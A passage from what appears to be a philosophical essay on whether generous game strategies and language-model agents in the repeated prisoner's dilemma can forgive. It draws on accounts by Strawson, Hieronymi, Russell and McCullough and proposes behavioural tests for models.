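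A feud that starts with an accident can consist almost entirely of deliberate acts and still leave both sides with only a misunderstanding to clear up, so the comparison with forgiveness still does not hold. If the players were people, the first to retaliate would wrongly believe that the other had meant to defect. The other would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and strike back. Each would have the excuse of not knowing what had really happened.

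Philosophers disagree about whether a victim who mistakes an accident for a wrong can forgive it. Many hold that nobody can forgive an innocent person, so a victim who gives up resentment over an accident has not forgiven anything. Others, including Pettigrove and Russell, think that people can forgive by mistake, just as they can blame by mistake. On the second view, a language model that believed its partner had betrayed it might forgive an accident. This view does not show that GTFT forgives, because GTFT has no beliefs about its partner's intentions.

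### Cooperating after a deliberate defection

Resuming cooperation can earn a player more than retaliating, even when the partner's defection was deliberate rather than a mistake. Suppose a partner defects once to see what it can get away with, then plays TFT. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player that overlooks the defection earns 60 points over the next 20 rounds. If it answers with TFT, the two take turns exploiting each other and it earns 50. If it answers with Grim, it earns 24.

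In theory, too, a selfish player deciding whether to cooperate with a reciprocator should weigh what it loses by cooperating once more against the effect on the partner's next move, so the reason for the partner's last defection does not matter. The player should cooperate as readily after a betrayal as after an accident, if the partner will behave the same way afterwards in both cases.

Some trained agents have resumed cooperation after a defection. Piche and colleagues trained language models in a game where every move was carried out as chosen, so no defection could have been an accident. The models retaliated against defections and then returned to cooperation. In Yao and colleagues' duopoly, an agent resumed cooperation after a staged betrayal, but only after its partner's conciliatory move had more than repaid its loss. A generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) player that doesn't retaliate against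 a defection never recovers its loss, which is closer to Hieronymi's idea that the forgiver bears the loss.

Excusing no longer explains these cases, so whether they count as forgiveness depends on the remaining conditions. The obvious reason to return to cooperation is that future cooperation is worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that nobody forgives for selfish reasons, and some propose calling the self-interested version "letting go of blame" instead. Others find this too strict. Therapists often advise people to forgive for their own happiness, and it would be odd to say that everyone who follows this advice fails to forgive. Russell goes further and considers the idea of a pill that brings about forgiveness coherent, while Hieronymi denies that taking one would count as forgiving.

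If Russell is right, how resentment fades hardly matters, and a prudent agent meets the condition on reasons. But forgiveness still requires some resentment, or at least an agent that could have felt it. *To Blame or to Forgive?* allows that a person with a forgiving disposition may forswear hostile feelings before they arise. Such a person can forgive without first being angry, but anger would have been natural for them. A strategy that consists of two probabilities cannot feel resentment, so it does not meet this requirement.

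Philosophers have also asked whether God and organised groups can forgive without feeling resentment. If God cannot feel injured, divine forgiveness cannot consist in overcoming resentment. Some theists suggest that God forgives by withholding punishment, being open to reconciliation, or cancelling a debt. Critics answer that these are mercy, reconciliation and debt relief, each of which can occur without forgiveness. Griswold denies that governments and other organised groups can forgive, because a group cannot feel resentment as a group. Others think a well-organised group can forgive by assessing a wrongdoer's remorse and resolving to stop blaming them.

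An artificial agent without feelings could forgive in the way these last philosophers describe. It would have to recognise that another agent had wronged it, weigh what that agent had done since, and commit to no longer holding the wrong against that agent. GTFT and WSLS do none of this. A language model can produce sentences that express all three steps, but this doesn't show whether it takes them.

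The moral counterpart of resuming cooperation too readily is condoning, which in one sense of the word means judging an act wrong but not resisting it strongly enough. The limit on generosity defines "strongly enough" precisely for strategies, because a player that exceeds the limit makes defection profitable for its partner. Claude 3 Haiku exceeded it in Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament.

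### Forgiveness as an evolved mechanism

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that human forgiveness began as a strategy, which the comparison so far has assumed it is not. They propose that people have an evolved system for revenge, which deters others from harming them. Because revenge can destroy a relationship worth keeping, in their account a second system holds it back and motivates friendly signals towards the offender. This second system depends mainly on estimates of how valuable the relationship will be and how likely the offender is to exploit the victim again.

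Both estimates have counterparts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The value of the relationship depends on the benefit of cooperation and the chance of another round, and the risk of exploitation depends on how the partner is likely to play. If McCullough and colleagues are right, a forgiving person solves the same problem as a well-tuned strategy, only with more information.

Their theory also explains why people excuse accidents. It uses the welfare tradeoff ratio, which is the weight one person gives to another's welfare compared with their own. Someone with a ratio of 1:2 would make the other person lose up to two units in order to gain one. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 3. In a single round, a deliberate defection therefore implies a ratio below two thirds. An accidental defection does the same damage but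 is no evidence about the ratio, so it gives the victim no reason to expect worse treatment in future. Strawson's distinction between the two people who tread on his hand therefore helps a victim predict how they will be treated, but GTFT ignores it.

The evidence for this view is suggestive but uneven. McCullough and colleagues cite a survey of 186 societies, 90% of which either practised blood feuds or individual revenge or had formally outlawed them in favour of courts. This supports a universal tendency to seek revenge, but it is not direct evidence that a system for forgiveness evolved.

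*The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* describes a study that tested the two estimates more directly, in over 350 students in romantic relationships. The students reported how they would respond to imagined betrayals and how they felt about the most damaging thing their partner had done in the previous three months. The risk of exploitation predicted forgiveness on both measures, as did the combination of risk with the value of the relationship. However, these are correlations between self-reports, and forgiving a partner may lead someone to rate that partner as safer.

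In *To Blame or to Forgive?*, Petersen and colleagues studied attitudes to crime in the United States and Denmark. People who judged a crime more severe wanted a stronger response, but severity did not predict whether they preferred retaliation or repair. That preference appeared to depend on the offender's expected future value to the individual or the group. The result fits the theory well, but preferring to rehabilitate criminals is quite different from forgiving someone who has wronged you.

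Philosophers can accept all this and still deny that it settles what forgiveness is. Strawson distinguishes the question of what generally causes resentment and forgiveness from the question of when they are reasonable. Natural selection may explain why people can do arithmetic, but a person adding up a bill is not thinking about survival, and natural selection does not determine whether the sum is right. Likewise, a system for preserving valuable relationships may explain why people can forgive, but a particular woman may forgive her brother because he is sorry.

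Findings on revenge support this separation of purpose and motive. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players changed groups after every round, so they could not benefit later from punishing a low contributor, but they punished anyway. McCullough and colleagues interpret this as anger, which evolved among people who dealt with each other repeatedly and operates even where it brings no benefit. If so, the players were not calculating the value of deterrence, even if anger exists because it deters. Butler's account of resentment includes both purpose and motive. He described resentment as a weapon against injustice and insisted that it responds to wrongs, not to mere harm.

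The reply supports the case for genuine forgiveness in artificial agents as much as it weakens it. If an attitude's origin does not determine what it is, then forgiveness that a model learned from human text or through reward could also be genuine, and nobody can dismiss it merely because a learning algorithm produced it.

It also suggests that the gap between strategic leniency and moral forgiveness is partly one of degree, since agents can be more or less sensitive to intentions, apologies and the value of a relationship. Contrite TFT is more sensitive to these than GTFT, and some language models may be much more sensitive than both. But adjusting q does not bring GTFT any closer to feeling resentment or judging that someone has wronged it. The evolutionary account shows that forgiving people and generous strategies face a common problem, but not that they solve it in the same way.

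### What an agent's behaviour could show

A strategy such as GTFT needs no behavioural test, because anyone can read its two probabilities and see that nothing else is there. A language model's workings are much harder to read, so researchers have to rely heavily on what it does and writes. The philosophical conditions suggest experiments that would narrow down the possibilities:

| Change between trials | What a difference in the model's response would suggest |
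|---|---|
| Describe the same defection as accidental or deliberate | The model takes intention into account. If it is lenient only after accidents, it excuses |
| Add or remove an apology at random | The apology affects its choice |
| Replace the apology with one for a different act | It responds to what the apology is about, and not just to polite words |
| Make the next round the last | Its leniency depends on future gains |
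| Hide its choice from the partner | It is managing the partner's reactions |

Under Hieronymi's account, an apology for the wrong thing can serve as the test. A victim who hears one has reason to explain the mistake, but no reason yet to forgive. A model that cooperated as often after such an apology as after one for the right thing would be responding to something other than the offender's change of mind.

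The last test adapts a distinction that McCullough and colleagues draw between two kinds of regard for others. People treat a feared colleague well only when the colleague might find out, but they look after their children and friends even in secret. Telling the two apart requires comparing how someone acts when the other person can find out with how they act when the other person can't. This is easy to arrange with two artificial agents, as long as the model believes that its choice is hidden.

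A model could pass all of these tests without ever having resented anything. It might take account of intentions and apologies because people do so in the text it learned from, or because it has an accurate picture of how a forgiving person behaves. Asking the model doesn't settle whether it felt resentment, since it can write that it felt betrayed and has let the betrayal go even if nothing in it corresponds to those words. People's reports about themselves are fallible too, but there are independent reasons to think that people can feel resentment.

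Failure on a test of forgiveness is also ambiguous. A model that keeps defecting after a sincere apology may hold the wrong against its partner, or it may have forgiven the partner but still not trust it. The prisoner's dilemma can't separate these cases, because defection both protects the model and punishes its partner. An experimenter could instead give the model one move that punishes the partner and another that protects the model without lowering the partner's payoff, such as giving up some of its own payoff to check the partner's work. A model that kept checking but stopped punishing would at least be behaving like someone who has forgiven and remains careful.
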